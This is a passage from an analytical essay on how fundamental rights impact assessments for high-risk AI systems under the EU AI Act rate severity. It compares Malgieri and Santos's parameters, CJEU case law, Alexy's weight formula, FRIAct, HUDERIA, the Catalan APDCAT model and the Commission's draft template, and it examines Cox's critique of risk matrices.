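| Group | What the assessor looks at | Problems that Malgieri and Santos concede |
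|---|---|---|
| Objective: the breach of a legal rule | How seriously the law treats the breach, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it lasts and how often it recurs, how widely it extends, and how many rules it breaks | Many laws do not rank breaches, and several articles may repeat one duty |
| Subjective: how people see the breach | The views of society, of the affected group, and of the individuals concerned | Media bias can distort opinion, and it is hard to ask individuals before anyone knows who they will be |
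| Adverse effects: changes in people's lives | Money, time, number of people affected, reversibility, health, lost opportunities and social standing | The same loss hurts people differently, and nobody can easily predict what will prove reversible |

The assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high. The subjective parameters give affected people a formal role in the rating. But Malgieri and Santos repeat a caution from the Danish Institute for Human Rights that a person may feel safe because a platform promises to anonymise her data, even though the anonymisation is flawed and outsiders can identify her.

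The framework works better as a checklist than as a scale. It would stop an office from looking only at money and health, the two fields where Malgieri and Santos think assessors can easily quantify damage. Malgieri and Santos call the parameters "additive" but also say that severity is not a simple calculation and that the assessor must consider the interference as a whole. They give no rule for combining a dozen ratings into one. Duration, reversibility and the number of people also each appear in both the objective group and the adverse effects, so an assessor who added up the "high" ratings would count a long and irreversible breach twice.

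An interference with a right is a violation if it is unjustified, whether it is severe or slight. This is a problem for Malgieri and Santos's spectrum, which puts violations at the far end, as if they were simply very severe interferences. Police who film a suspect's living room with a valid warrant interfere gravely with his privacy without violating it. A website that unlawfully passes on one visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, violates a right even though the interference is slight. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion on the worker may be just as deep when the system is allowed.

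So severity and justification are separate questions. An interference is either justified or not, but its severity can plausibly be placed on a spectrum. Malgieri and Santos blur the two again when they start the assessment from a breach of a legal rule. A benefits system could comply with every statute and still expose applicants' lives in great detail, yet Malgieri and Santos's objective parameters would not apply because there would be no breach to rate.

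### How judges grade an interference

EU judges grade the severity of an interference before deciding whether it is justified, most visibly in cases about telephone and internet records. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the CJEU considered laws that made companies keep everyone's traffic and location data. It found the interference so serious that only fighting serious crime could potentially justify it, and then held that even this aim did not justify keeping everyone's data. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police looking for a stolen phone wanted the names and addresses of people who had used SIM cards in it. The Court did not consider this a serious interference, so investigating an ordinary crime was a good enough reason.

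Malgieri and Santos take these judgments as confirmation that severity can be measured, along with one from a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, in which the CJEU (2020) referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference". The judgments do confirm that courts rank interferences and that the ranking can decide a case. But the ranking in these cases has only two levels, serious and not serious, and the judges require more important reasons for serious interferences. This can rule out a weak justification, but it does not show which of two serious interferences is worse.

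The grades can also change. In 2020 the CJEU called the general retention of IP addresses a serious interference. In a later case about HADOPI, a French agency that pursued online piracy, the CJEU (2024) held that keeping IP addresses need not be a serious interference if companies store them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. In *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, accuses the Court of revising its case law to suit governments that had ignored it for a decade. A defender of the Court could answer that strict separation makes it a different interference. Either way, an assessor cannot copy the word "serious" from an old judgment without checking which safeguards the judges had in mind.

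The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, also grades interference with rights. According to Malgieri and Santos, it considers both what is objectively at stake and how the applicant perceives it. It has called the right to life and the ban on torture the "most fundamental provisions" of the Convention. But the Convention contains no general ranking of rights, and the order in which it lists them does not indicate their importance.

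### What damages measure

Courts sometimes go further and put a sum of money on an effect that has no price. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man living in Germany. According to CJEU's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025), he had used his Facebook account to register for an event through a Commission website, and the site passed his IP address to Facebook's owner in the United States. The judges found that this had left him in "some uncertainty" about what happened to his data. It is unclear whether the €400 measures the size of the interference, because the judges awarded the amount he had asked for and did not say what they would have awarded if he had asked for more.

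He also claimed €800 because the Commission had infringed his right of access to information. The judges dismissed this claim because they found no damage of the kind he alleged. So when a court awards no damages, that doesn't mean the authorities respected the right.

In October 2025, the same court awarded 125 times as much, €50,000, to a scientist at a Greek university. The EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about an investigation into an EU-funded project she led. The release unlawfully processed her personal data and conveyed false information about her (Wahl 2025, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*). The award covered damage to her reputation and dignity, a withdrawn offer of a professorship, and documented effects on her health, according to a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages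 for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*.

Both cases concerned unlawful handling of personal data by the Commission or its anti-fraud office. The awards put them in the order most people would expect, but they compare the consequences rather than the seriousness of the infringements. *Liability for non material damage under the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the same distinction. Once a claimant has shown real damage, compensation follows however serious or trivial the infringement was. The judges also set the amounts by what seems fair, and Latham & Watkins mention cases in which they awarded a symbolic €1. In a 2024 judgment that Malgieri and Santos cite, the CJEU held that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage, so an assessor cannot assume that a bruise is worse than a humiliation.

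A long series of awards might show more than two awards can. *Measuring Violations of Human Rights* (2016), by Szilvia Altwicker-Hamori, Tilmann Altwicker and Anne Peters, empirically analyses what the Strasbourg court awards for non-pecuniary damage. Malgieri and Santos cite it beside intensity, consequences and duration, the three elements that lawyers usually consider when they judge gravity. Such a study can test whether judges award more money for worse violations, and so whether they rank violations consistently. It cannot show that the amounts are right, because there is no independent measure of the violation to compare them with.

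In 2021, while preparing the AI Act, the Commission said it could not put the impact on fundamental rights into money. That is compatible with judges awarding damages, because a judge has to decide a disputed sum for one claimant and one proven breach. The Commission would have had to price breaches that had not happened, to people nobody could identify, and EU judges have since awarded sums as different as €400 and €50,000 for unlawful handling of personal data.

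### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy offers the best-known account of how judges could weigh a right against a competing interest without money. He set out his weight formula in the early 2000s as a way to make the last step of the proportionality test explicit. By that step a court has already accepted that the measure serves a legitimate aim and that no milder measure would work as well. It still has to ask whether the gain is worth the loss. In simplified notation, the formula is:

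W = (I<sub>1</sub> × A<sub>1</sub> × C<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (I<sub>2</sub> × A<sub>2</sub> × C<sub>2</sub>)

The top line is for the right and the bottom line is for the competing interest. I is intensity, meaning how seriously the measure interferes with the right, or how seriously the competing interest would suffer without the measure. It is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. A is abstract weight, the importance of the right or interest apart from the case. C is how certain the court can be about the facts and assumptions behind each side. It is 1 if they are reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the right prevails, and if it is below 1, the competing interest does.

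Suppose a city wants its housing office to check applicants' bank records automatically in order to find fraud. The check may expose intimate details of their lives, which would be a serious interference with privacy, but it is only plausible that the system would go that far. Without the check the city would certainly suffer a moderate loss from fraud. If privacy and the prevention of fraud have the same abstract weight, say 1, then:

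W = (4 × 1 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1 × 1) = 1

The two sides tie, and in a tie Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature, so a court would let the check stand. If the city's own tests confirmed that the system exposes intimate details, certainty would rise to 1 and W to 2, and the balance would favor privacy.

To use the formula, the city has to state the judgements it relies on. Someone who disagrees with the result can then object specifically to "moderate" or "plausible" rather than to the decision in general. Alexy wanted the formula to lay out the steps of balancing much as a syllogism lays out the steps of applying a rule, but a syllogism does not show that its premises are true.

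Before a system is in use, nearly everything an assessor knows about it is uncertain, a difficulty that courts rarely face. An assessor using the formula would therefore have to discount many serious interferences. At a certainty of ¼, a serious interference has the same weight as a light one that is certain (4 × ¼ = 1 × 1). This is far from the severity-first approach, and it would reward a deployer for not investigating a danger. In court, the opposing party can bring evidence to raise the certainty, but nobody has that role when a deployer fills in its own FRIA.

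The tie also depends on the numbers assigned to intensity. On a scale of 1, 2, 3, the bank check would go ahead, because 3 × ½ is less than 2. On a scale of 1, 3, 9, privacy would prevail, by 4½ to 3. Alexy chose a scale that doubles because he thinks a right resists more and more strongly as the interference deepens. This is a reason for the steps to grow, but not for them to double rather than triple.

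### Objections to balancing, and Alexy's replies

Many critics reject the idea of weighing a right against a competing interest. *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, a review of Francisco Urbina's book against proportionality, describes the "maximisation account" as one of his main targets. On this account, a judge should choose the option that does best overall for the right and the competing interest together. This requires a common unit, and privacy and public money have none. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared such weighing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

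Alexy replies that courts compare how serious the interference is with how important it is to satisfy the competing interest, rather than comparing privacy with money directly, and that they judge both from the standpoint of the same constitution. He starts with easy cases. A duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets is a light interference with a tobacco company's freedom to do business, a ban on all tobacco products would be a serious one, and the health risks of smoking are a weighty reason to act. Anyone who accepts these three statements has compared a freedom with a health interest.

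Alexy's best-known example is harder. *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine, called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression. It found that the first phrase, part of a running joke about many people, did not harm the officer enough to justify damages, but that the second was a serious attack on his personality. On Alexy's reading, the interferences in the dispute over "cripple" were serious on both sides, so that part of the lower court's decision stood.

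The example shows that judges can give reasons for a grade, but not that two courts would reach the same one. A reader who found "born murderer" deeply humiliating could apply the same formula and reach the opposite result. Alexy accepts that the formula does not produce the grades. His reply therefore answers the charge that balancing is irrational better than it answers the charge that balancing is not measurement.

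In *Logic of proportionality*, Sartor tries to defend treating interference with a right as a quantity without assigning it a number. Drawing on psychology, he argues that people and animals can process approximate magnitudes without symbols, and that this kind of reasoning still has to obey the laws of arithmetic. A person can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting either. Anyone who doubts that impression can count the birds, but two judges who disagree about how serious an interference is have no similar way to check.

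Other critics say that some rights should never be balanced against other interests. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that balancing would break down the "firewall" that rights put around a person. The Convention allows no exception to the ban on torture, even in a national emergency. Alexy answers that a right's resistance grows so fast as interference with it becomes more serious that almost nothing can outweigh an extreme interference. But the three-step scale cannot express this, because its highest value is 4. If officials claimed that torture would save lives, both sides could be rated serious, certain and of the highest abstract weight, and W would be 1. The protection has to come from a rule that keeps torture out of the calculation. The AI Act's prohibitions do the same for some uses of AI.

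Ferrigno, Rotolo, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose a way to assess the proportionality of AI systems without numbers. The assessor describes how people might use the system, moving from general situations to specific ones, and identifies the legal duties and rights that each use affects. Where two rights conflict, the assessor argues for a priority between them that holds for that type of case, and sets it aside when a new circumstance justifies an exception. A housing office might conclude that it may check income against bank records, except where the records would reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. The method handles new facts well. It is less useful to a regulator deciding which of fifty systems to inspect first, because it produces reasoned priorities for each system without ranking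 the systems against each other. Ferrigno and colleagues leave the formal model and the algorithms to future work.

### What indicators leave out

Malgieri and Santos describe a basic disagreement between business scholars who think anything can be quantified and human rights scholars who are reluctant to try. They cite the American anthropologist Sally Engle Merry as an example of the reluctant side. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), Merry studied how international bodies produce statistics on human rights, violence against women and sex trafficking. She objected more to what happens before and after counting than to counting itself.

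Counting experiences requires first deciding which ones to treat as the same. UN statisticians designing indicators of violence against women asked for the rate of physical violence by severity, frequency and relationship to the perpetrator. A survey that sorts acts into moderate and severe will probably classify a slap as moderate. For a woman whose husband controls her money and has threatened to kill her, the slap may be a warning, but the category records only the blow. Merry argues that such choices depend heavily on the experts who make them and on existing data, so experiences that have not been counted before tend to stay uncounted.

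Once a rating is made, the choices behind it are no longer visible. The US State Department sorts countries into tiers according to what their governments do about human trafficking, such as passing laws and prosecuting traffickers. The tiers do not measure how much trafficking there is or what happens to its victims, but readers can easily take a good tier as a sign that a country has little trafficking. This gives governments a reason to work on whatever improves their tier.

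The same could happen to a rating of "medium" for privacy in a FRIA. The housing office might have reached it because the breach would be short, because few people would suffer it, or because nobody asked the applicants who would mind most. A table containing only the rating would not show which reason led to it. Merry wanted people to use numbers together with qualitative accounts of the situations they describe. For the housing office, that would mean printing the reasons and the applicants' own words beside the rating.

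## How do current methods rate an AI system's impact on rights?

Several methods for conducting a FRIA exist, and they differ most in how much calculation they involve. In some, the assessor expresses each judgement as a number and a formula determines whether the project may go ahead, while in others the assessor only answers questions in prose.

Suppose a city receives 10,000 job applications, 6,000 from women and 4,000 from men. An AI tool scores every CV, and recruiters read only the 2,000 with the highest scores. In a trial, 26 per cent of the men's CVs reached a recruiter but only 16 per cent of the women's, apparently because the tool marks down career breaks. The supplier keeps all the CVs for two years, and some mention an illness or a disability. Recruitment tools are high-risk and the city is a public body, so it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The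 Charter rights most obviously at stake are non-discrimination (Article 21) and the protection of personal data (Article 8).

### FRIAct: a score out of 100 for each right

FRIAct relies on calculation more than the other current methods. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues built it from a questionnaire about the system and a matrix about the rights.

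The questionnaire begins with unscored open questions about the system's purpose and the people it affects. Multiple-choice questions follow, and each answer has a risk level from 1 to 10. Some answers have a fixed level. For others, the assessor chooses from a range, such as 4 to 10 for a self-learning algorithm. The assessor averages the levels within each section and then averages the sections to get a single "questionnaire risk indicator" for the whole system.

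Suppose the city answers one question in each of five sections. The tool is self-learning (the city picks 6), the supplier gives no warranty for some of the training data (5), nobody can explain some of its components (5), recruiters can override it (6), and the supplier can correct unfair behaviour (1). The indicator is 4.6, or 46 when rescaled to a maximum of 100.

A few answers are "blocking", meaning the assessment stops until someone changes the system. One is that the decision depends completely on the AI system and nobody can override it. The city's recruiters could open any of the 8,000 low-scoring CVs, but they never do, so an honest official could choose either this answer, which halts the project, or another that adds a 6 to an average.

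The matrix takes the rights of the Charter one at a time, up to all 50. For each, the assessor rates four things from 1 to 10:

- intensity, the worst harm that could plausibly result;
- effort of remediation, meaning how hard it would be to reverse;
- likelihood, the chance that an error by the system will harm the right;
- robustness, which the assessor adds only once the system is running, and which is 10 minus its performance out of 10.

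Short descriptions guide the choice. An intensity of 7 or 8 is "severe", and a likelihood of 7 or 8 is "likely". A companion guide suggests questions for each right, such as whether the system gives clear reasons for its decisions (Article 47). The formulas are:

Severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) ÷ 2

Probability = (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2, or likelihood alone before deployment

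Impact significance = severity × probability

FRIAct score = 0.3 × questionnaire indicator + 0.7 × impact significance

A right that scores below 50 passes. From 50 to 75, the organisation must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment, and at 75 or above it cannot develop the system as planned. The city might fill in the matrix like this:

| | Non-discrimination | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
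| Intensity | 8 | 5 |
| Effort of remediation | 6 | 5 |
| Severity | 7 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 7 | 4 |
| Impact significance | 49 | 20 |
| FRIAct score | 48.1 | 27.8 |

Both rights pass, so the city could go ahead with a tool that it rated as likely to cause severe discrimination. FRIAct describes both 7 and 8 as "likely", but if the city had put the likelihood at 8 instead of 7, the score would have been 53 and it would have had to act.

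This calculation does not include the number of applicants, 10,000. Cosentini and colleagues list population exposure among the matrix's indicators in their introduction, but the matrix has no entry for it. The size of the affected group can influence the result only through the description of "severe" intensity, which mentions broad-scale harm. A town with 200 applicants could get the same score with the same tool.

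The non-discrimination score can fall sharply once the tool is running. If the supplier reports that the tool is 90 per cent accurate, robustness is 1, the probability drops from 7 to 4, and the score falls to 33.4 with the same questionnaire answers. But a tool can be 90 per cent accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes about women, so overall accuracy is the wrong evidence for rating its impact on the right to non-discrimination.

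### How FRIAct rated a credit-scoring system

Cosentini and colleagues demonstrate the method on LoanLens, a fictitious system that helps bank staff decide on personal loans. A conventional model calculates a credit score from four kinds of financial data. A generative AI chatbot then presents the score to a staff member. The staff member can ask the chatbot about the applicant's documents and can override the score if they give reasons.

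They gave human dignity (Article 1) the maximum intensity of 10, because they think a wrongful refusal severely damages a person's sense of agency and worth. For every right they assessed, however, they set the effort of remediation at 2 and the likelihood at 1, on the grounds that a human makes the final decision. The calculation for dignity is therefore:

Impact significance = ((10 + 2) ÷ 2) × 1 = 6

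FRIAct score = 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5

No right scored higher than that before deployment. After deployment, the highest score was 18.6, partly because the questionnaire for running systems adds a section on ownership and control, where LoanLens got the worst possible level.

These low scores rest on the assumption that staff will catch the system's errors, but the example gives no evidence that they do. A loan officer who sees a red rating may simply accept it. The scores also conflict with the severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues find in the AI Act, because multiplying by a likelihood of 1 makes even the maximum intensity look mild.

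The choice of rights matters as much as the scores. Cosentini and colleagues selected nine, including the right to marry and the rights of the elderly, but left out non-discrimination and data protection. Earlier in the same assessment, they had named foreigners, women and people with disabilities as groups that might suffer from algorithmic bias. A right left out of the matrix gets no score, so a system cannot fail on it. Of the nine, the closest to non-discrimination is the integration of persons with disabilities (Article 26), and its score would not change if a system refused too many women.

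### Why its developers wanted numbers

Cosentini and colleagues want a method that different organisations can repeat in the same way and that ends in a "Go/No-Go" decision before the system goes into use. A number makes that possible because anyone can compare it with a threshold. They call the 30/70 weighting "of course arbitrary", say the same of the thresholds, and offer both as starting points. The matrix has the larger weight because it covers each right separately, while the questionnaire indicator is the same for all of them. They call the matrix "semi-quantitative" because most of its numbers are the assessor's judgements converted into scores, and they say only robustness is truly quantitative.

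The method has a commercial history. *Fundamental rights and artificial intelligence impact assessment* (Bertaina, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2025) presented the earlier version as a new quantitative methodology. Four of the seven researchers also worked on FRIAct, which extends the method to generative AI. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, had entered a tool with the same two stages for a banking innovation award in June 2024. According to Qorus' *Fundamental Rights and AI Impact Assessment* (2024), the bank described a survey that identifies threats and a matrix that measures the impact on each right, and listed the benefits as accountability and concreteness. Banks that score loan applicants will have to carry out FRIAs themselves, and they are used to making decisions by comparing a score with a cut-off.

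FRIAct also doesn't account for whether an interference with a right is justified, which a court would regard as decisive, even though Cosentini and colleagues explain that EU law allows proportionate limits on most rights. The city would get the same data protection score whether it kept applicants' CVs to defend itself against legal claims or because it forgot to delete them.

Ferrigno and colleagues describe a model that does include this step. It adapts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's approach to climate risk, in which harm depends on the hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. The assessor first estimates the size of the risk in a specific scenario, then uses a balancing test to decide whether the measure is suitable. They apply the model to a system that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. The order matters because the same software creates different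 risks when a judge uses it to decide on bail than when a prison uses it to allocate places on a training course. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a system's intended use largely determines whether it is high-risk.

### The risk index number and HUDERIA

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a simpler calculation for the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation that includes the Strasbourg court and is separate from the EU. The assessor gives each possible harm a "risk index number" by adding scores for how grave the harm could be, how many rights-holders it could affect, and how likely it is. The number was meant to help a project team see which risks to deal with first.

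If gravity and likelihood are each scored from 1 to 4, a harm with the highest gravity and lowest likelihood gets 4 out of a possible 16 when the scores are multiplied. When they are added, it gets 5 out of a possible 8, so a grave but improbable harm stays in the upper half of the list. The number of people affected also counts directly, unlike in FRIAct. Ruggie's test treats that number as part of severity, so two of the three terms measure severity and one measures likelihood.

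The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment) on 28 November 2024 without the earlier numerical score. Cosentini and colleagues summarise the method's focus as identifying risks, assessing impacts, evaluating governance and continuing to reduce the risks over time. Assessors consider probability and Ruggie's three aspects of severity, but HUDERIA has no formula for combining them into a score.

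The change makes sense because HUDERIA is guidance that governments with different legal systems and regulators may use in whole or in part. A single formula would have required them to agree on how to weigh 10,000 mildly affected people against one gravely affected person, which human rights treaties do not settle. The drawback is that two countries could both follow HUDERIA and still rank the same risks differently.

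### Mantelero's four levels

Mantelero's model falls between the formulas and the plain questionnaires. His paper *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the elements of a template. He then led a working group that turned them into a practical method with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority. APDCAT presented the method to the Catalan parliament in January 2025.

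APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) divides the assessment into three phases: planning and scoping, data collection and risk analysis, and risk management. During the analysis, the assessor chooses the rights that the system may affect and rates each one as low, medium, high or very high on four points: how probable the harm is, how much of the affected population it could reach (exposure), how grave it would be, and how much effort it would take to overcome.

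The assessor then uses tables instead of formulas to combine the ratings. Probability and exposure determine the likelihood, and gravity and effort determine the severity. A risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, gives the overall level for that right.

For the city's tool, the assessor might rate non-discrimination high on all four points. Probability is high because the trial already showed a gap, and exposure is high because most applicants are women. Gravity is high because the tool can keep someone from getting a job, and effort is high because the city will have filled the post by the time anyone discovers the mistake. The overall level is therefore high. For data protection, the assessor might choose medium on all four points, since only some CVs contain sensitive details and the city can order the supplier to delete them.

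The two results stay separate. The city then has to propose measures and rate the risk again, which gives the "residual risk". It might tell the supplier to make the tool ignore career breaks, and have recruiters read a random sample of the low-scoring CVs. These measures should lower the probability, while the gravity of losing a job stays the same. The city can check whether the probability fell by repeating the trial and comparing the two percentages again. Otherwise, the residual rating is only what the city hopes will happen.

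A table still contains judgements about how much one factor counts against another. Its designer had to decide, for example, what level results from very high gravity and low probability. But a critic can dispute that one cell, whereas in FRIAct the result follows from the scales, the averages and the multiplication together.

### Four tests and a free program

The working group tested the model on four real AI projects, in education, worker management, access to healthcare, and welfare services. The worker management case is the closest to the city's CV tool. Politecnico di Torino, Mantelero's university, concluded from the tests that assessors don't need long checklists and can focus on the main ways a system affects rights. In its view, a well-designed FRIA places no excessive burden on organisations.

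The tests are good evidence that organisations can complete the form for real systems. They are weaker evidence about how much work the form takes, because APDCAT ran them within a network of Catalan data protection officers, who already had experience of impact assessments and could consult the model's author. The case studies also don't show whether a second team, given the same project, would have chosen the same levels.

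Mantelero relies on experts to choose the levels. Politecnico di Torino's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025) reports that he stressed the importance of expert-based assessment at a meeting of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna in October 2024. APDCAT likewise recommends teams that combine knowledge of AI, fundamental rights and risk management. Expertise may make the ratings more consistent, but it does not replace applicants' own knowledge of the harm.

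In October 2026 APDCAT released the model as free software. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes six steps, from a description of the system to the four ratings, the measures and the residual risk. The program works in Catalan, Spanish and English, and produces a report in PDF or Word. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The program runs on the user's own computer and makes no remote connections. This protects confidential details, but it also means the software doesn't send APDCAT any ratings it could use to check whether similar systems get similar levels.

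The model has spread beyond the organisations that tested it. By mid-2025, the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities had adopted it, according to APDCAT. Catalan data protection officers also have a joint form for organisations that must complete both a DPIA and a FRIA, DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. The template has a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. It is 64 pages long, so organisations that combine the two assessments still face a long document, whatever the tests showed about avoiding long checklists.

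### Why the Horizon Europe note refuses a total

Mantelero's May 2026 note for researchers applies the same approach to projects seeking money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for the ethics experts who review their proposals. According to Rijo, reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one, so the note may influence projects even though it creates no legal duty. An annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter, which helps prevent assessors from overlooking a right, as happened with LoanLens.

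The note does not average across rights, so a medium rating for data protection cannot lower a high rating for non-discrimination. In NomoGaia's ratings, by contrast, benefits offset harms. FRIAct also scores each right separately, but it adds the same questionnaire indicator to every score, so a well-documented system scores lower on every right, including rights unrelated to the documentation.

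Mantelero's criticism of the DPIA shows most clearly why he treats rights separately. A DPIA is meant to cover all the rights that data processing might affect, but he argues that in practice assessors justify their decision in the terms of data protection law, which hides what the decision means for the other rights. In a DPIA of the CV tool, an official might ask whether the city has a legal basis for using the CVs, how long it keeps them and whether they are accurate. The tool could do well on all three and still rank women lower because of career breaks that their CVs accurately record.

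Some of the note is out of date, since its sources are from early 2024 and it does not mention the later deadlines that EU lawmakers set in 2026. This affects its account of the law more than its method, which does not depend on the dates.

Using levels instead of numbers also makes it harder for the organisation to compare products. If the city's tool is rated high for one right and medium for another, and a rival product is rated the reverse, the method gives the city no way to choose between them. Officials will have to argue about which problem is worse and write down their reasons. Mantelero would probably see this as the purpose of the exercise, but an official who has to compare thirty products may well want a score.

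### What the Commission's draft template asks

The official template for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) may not involve any calculation. The Commission's AI Office, which *Article 27* requires to provide the template, published a draft on 16 November 2026 after taking advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that follows the Article's first paragraph, so its questions cover the six items that every FRIA must set out.

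The announcement mentions no score, scale or level, and *Article 27* does not require one. The draft comes with an explanatory notice on topics such as who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The topics the Commission names do not include how to judge whether a harm is severe.

For the CV tool, the city could answer the question on risks in a few sentences. It could write that the tool tends to rank people with career breaks lower, that most of those people are women, that 16 per cent of women's CVs reached a recruiter in the trial against 26 per cent of men's, and that the supplier holds health details from some applicants for two years. This answer contains more measurement than the matrix score of 49, because both percentages come from counting CVs. It also lets an applicant, a union or an inspector see exactly what the problem is. But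 the city could equally write that "the system may involve a risk of bias, which human oversight will mitigate", and the questions would look just as fully answered.

The Commission says it chose this design to simplify compliance. Article 27 calls for a questionnaire, including an automated tool, that helps deployers meet their duties "in a simplified manner", and the Commission plans to publish the final version as an online form on its website. A rating method would have been harder to simplify, since a small housing association would need to learn the difference between "high" and "very high" before it could answer.

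*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that the temptation to treat the FRIA as a simple checklist is strong and dangerous. Mantelero also dislikes checklists, but his working group argued that long ones waste effort. Asking fewer questions would reduce the wasted effort, but preventing box-ticking requires questions that an organisation cannot answer without investigating, such as how many women's CVs reached a recruiter.

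The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it plans to choose a balanced mix of sectors, sizes and member states. These trials will show whether deployers understand the questions. They could also show how much the answers vary if the AI Office compared those from two deployers with similar systems.

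Once the Commission adopts the final version, deployers will have to use it. A city that prefers FRIAct or the Catalan program could still use either to prepare its answer on risks and include the resulting scores or levels. The market surveillance authority would then receive some answers with a number out of 100, some with a level from low to very high, and some with neither. To decide which deployers to inspect first, it would have to read the descriptions, since the same tool in the same trial can get a 48 from FRIAct and a "high" from the Catalan program.

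## Do the ratings hold up as measurements?

No formula converts FRIAct's 48 for the city's recruitment tool into the Catalan program's "high" the way one converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, and no independent instrument exists to check either rating. We can still test the ratings by changing the labels to see whether the order stays the same, asking which event a likelihood refers to, comparing the rules for combining likelihood with severity, and checking whether different assessors reach the same result.

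### Multiplying ranks

Suppose the city rates two harms from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity, then multiplies the two ratings. The first harm, qualified applicants losing an interview because of a career break, gets 3 for both. The second, a leak of health details from the stored CVs, gets 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity. The products are 9 and 8, so the city deals with the lost interviews first.

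If the four severity levels are relabeled 1, 2, 4 and 16, the lost interviews score 3 × 4 = 12 and the leak scores 2 × 16 = 32. The leak now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about either harm. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them doesn't help, because the two harms tie at 6 with the old labels but score 7 and 18 with the new ones.

Averages of ranks have the same weakness, as the scores for mines and plantations showed. With products, the point where the order flips is easy to find. The leak comes first whenever level 4 is more than one and a half times as grave as level 3. An assessor who writes "very high" instead of "high" has not said whether the impact is that much graver.

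Some comparisons survive any relabelling that keeps the levels in order. A grid of four likelihood levels and four severity levels has 16 cells, which make 120 pairs. In 84 of those pairs, one cell is at least as high as the other on both scales, so it ranks higher under any labels that rise with each level. In the other 36, one harm is likelier and the other is graver, so the ranking depends on the labels. Those 36 include the hardest comparisons for rights, between common mild harms and rare grave ones.

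### What Cox found about risk matrices

With a risk matrix, the assessor looks up the result in a table, so the arithmetic behind it is hidden. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such tables can mislead even when probability and loss are perfectly measurable. As quoted by Talbot, a risk consultant who defends matrices, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 per cent. It can also give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

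An example with money shows how the last error happens. A benefits office calls a probability below 50 per cent low and a loss below €500 low. Its matrix rates a risk low if both are low, and medium if one is low and the other high. One kind of mistake has a 40 per cent chance of costing a household €350, an expected loss of €140. Another has a 70 per cent chance of costing it €50, an expected loss of €35. The matrix rates the €140 risk low and the €35 risk medium.

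Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when probability falls as severity rises. Suppose the probability of each mistake and its loss in thousands of euros always add up to 0.75, as they do in both examples above. Then every mistake the office rates low has an expected loss above €125, and every mistake it rates medium has an expected loss below €125. If the office used its matrix to decide which of a low-rated and a medium-rated mistake was worse, it would always be wrong, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that this pattern is quite common, since many situations mix frequent small harms with rare serious ones. The pattern probably holds for most AI systems in public offices too.

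Careful design can prevent some of these errors. But JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges in a matrix, and that many practitioners use those in their company's documents. Most of the papers examined for its article had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of a matrix ranking two hazards in the wrong order, and favours replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Those methods work only if severity has a unit. Cox could identify the error because he knew the true order of the hazards. Nobody knows the true order of a privacy harm and a discrimination harm, so nobody could tell if a matrix had reversed them.

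### Which event is likely?

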